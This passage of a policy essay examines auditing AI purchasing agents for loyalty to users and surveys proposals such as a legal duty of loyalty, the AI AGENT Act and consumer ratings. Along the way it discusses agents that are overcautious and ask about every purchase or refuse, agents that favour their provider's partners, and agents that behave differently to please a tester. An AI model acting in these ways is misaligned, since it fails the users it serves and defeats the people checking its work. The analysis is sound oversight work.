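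Privacy is a more serious objection. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, warns that an agent with access to several accounts could infer a user's health problems, financial distress or immigration status. A file that explained why the agent chose one clinic over another might contain all of this.

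Auditors can reduce the risk by inventing users and giving the agent test orders, or by examining real files only with the user's permission. But invented users have tidier preferences than real ones, and people who agree to share their files may not be typical.

The cost of an audit is easier to assess. Two experts would need about 200 hours to review 300 orders. At $100 an hour, that comes to $20,000. A firm that spends $5 million a year through its agent would recover this if the review saved it more than 0.4% of that spending. The review makes no sense for a person who spends $3,000 a year, but a consumer group could test one agent on behalf of the agent's million users for two cents per user.

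Audits could also make agents overcautious, because an agent that asks about every purchase gives an auditor little to criticise. To counter this, auditors can count unnecessary questions and refusals as failures, as some tests already do, and include cases where the right choice was to take a risk.

Auditors may impose their own values, as Power argued about audits in general. Agreeing on the criteria beforehand helps, but the person who drafts them can still omit what matters most to someone else. A shopper who pays more to buy from a local supplier will look wasteful under criteria that mention only price and quality. An auditor could recalculate the verdict with different weights on the criteria and show the principal whether it changes.

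In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) objects on technical grounds that reliable explanations of why an agent acted aren't yet available. An agent's honest mistake about a user's preferences may also be hard to distinguish from favouritism towards its provider.

An auditor may be unable to tell from a single purchase whether a mistake was disloyal, but a large number of mistakes provides more evidence. If the provider's commercial partners sell half of the suitable products but benefit from 80 of the agent's 100 mistakes, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The agent might still favor the partners for an innocent reason, such as having more training data about their brands. The auditor would have to test the agent with the partnership removed before calling it disloyal.

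Goodman also worries about a problem that no audit can detect. Choosing for ourselves, even in a shop, can help us work out what we value. An agent that repeats someone's past choices may give that person fewer chances to change, and an auditor who checks the agent against those choices would find nothing wrong.

### Who should set the standard?

Different bodies can settle the four kinds of disagreement. Auditors can settle estimates of risk if they have the records, but the principal should set the weights. When principals conflict, whoever has authority over both should decide. The law should set at least the minimum owed to outsiders, since a principal has a reason to undervalue them. Adults should normally decide between their own wishes and welfare, within the limits legislatures set on lending, gambling or medicine.

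The least intrusive proposal is to let each principal and provider agree on a standard. Greenwood suggests providers could sell agents with contractual duties of loyalty, care and obedience as a premium service. A firm that cared little about laptop prices could choose the ordinary version. But under OpenAI's current business terms, the company and its customers aren't each other's agents, so a customer who wanted such duties would have to negotiate for them, which most consumers can't do.

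Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty. They don't think disclosure of conflicts is enough, because consumers may lack the time to assess it, have no good alternative, or never see the options the agent rejected. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, not on the software. These companies would have at least four obligations:

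- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- to prevent the agent from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- to use data from the agent's work only for the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- to get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

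The duty would apply only within the task the user delegated, and would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. Its model is the 1974 American law on workplace pensions, which makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce the duty, because users rarely notice disloyalty and each loses little.

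These obligations would catch an agent that hid the $810 laptop because another seller paid a commission, but they would do little about an agent that never looked for it. The brief's specific obligations concern conflicts, data and consent, and none requires a competent search.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further, but it isn't law. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Soon afterwards, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there and likely to change.

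The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would give consumers the right to use outside agents on the largest online platforms. In return, providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and their agents would have to meet duties of loyalty and care. The June text (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require an agent to show the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in similar circumstances. This standard is close to asking what a competent agent could have done, and is much stricter than the gross negligence test for company directors.

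The draft doesn't resolve the disagreement about wishes and welfare. It forbids an agent to cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or to act against the user's directions, but it gives neither rule priority. If a man with diabetes asks for cola, the agent could breach the first rule by ordering it, and arguably the second by changing his order. Users can't settle the matter themselves, because they can't waive or modify these duties by any form of consent.

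An agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except any the user has told it to delete. That exception respects privacy, but a user who deletes the records may later be unable to show why a purchase was bad. The records could also omit the offers the agent ignored, because the duty covers only the actions it takes.

Under the draft, the FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certified agent would be presumed to have complied with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or large platform, but this rule would still allow three providers to each supply a third of a certifier's income, leaving it wholly dependent on the companies it assesses. A common fund that assigned certifiers at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would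 better protect their independence.

Opponents have different objections to the bill. PYMNTS's *Bill to Regulate AI Agents Surfaces in US Senate* reports that some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors could mean less advertising revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiles, perhaps pushing providers towards subscriptions. It also notes that the bill doesn't say who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one far more expensive than expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider.

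Goodman is more sympathetic but doubts that the FTC is independent enough, after a 2026 Supreme Court decision let the president dismiss its commissioners. An administration could favour some providers when deciding which agents to register. Goodman doesn't think the lack of good auditing tools is fatal to the bill, because legal requirements can push companies to develop them.

Ratings would leave more of the choice to consumers. The Loyal Agents initiative, run by Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, plans an "open neutral rating service" for agents. The service would use AI judges and test agents' loyalty in simulated environments. The lab also plans to produce a handbook on the duties of care and loyalty, and to research which trust labels work for consumers.

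Consumer Reports has long tested products for the public. Its *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A rating service could test the agent with thousands of invented buyers to see whether commissions sway its choice, which no individual shopper could do.

Unlike a dishwasher, an agent might change its behaviour to please a tester. A single score would hide the choice of weights, so the service could publish separate scores and let users set the weights. The initiative also builds prototype agents, so it would need to keep that work separate from its ratings or let someone else rate its agents.
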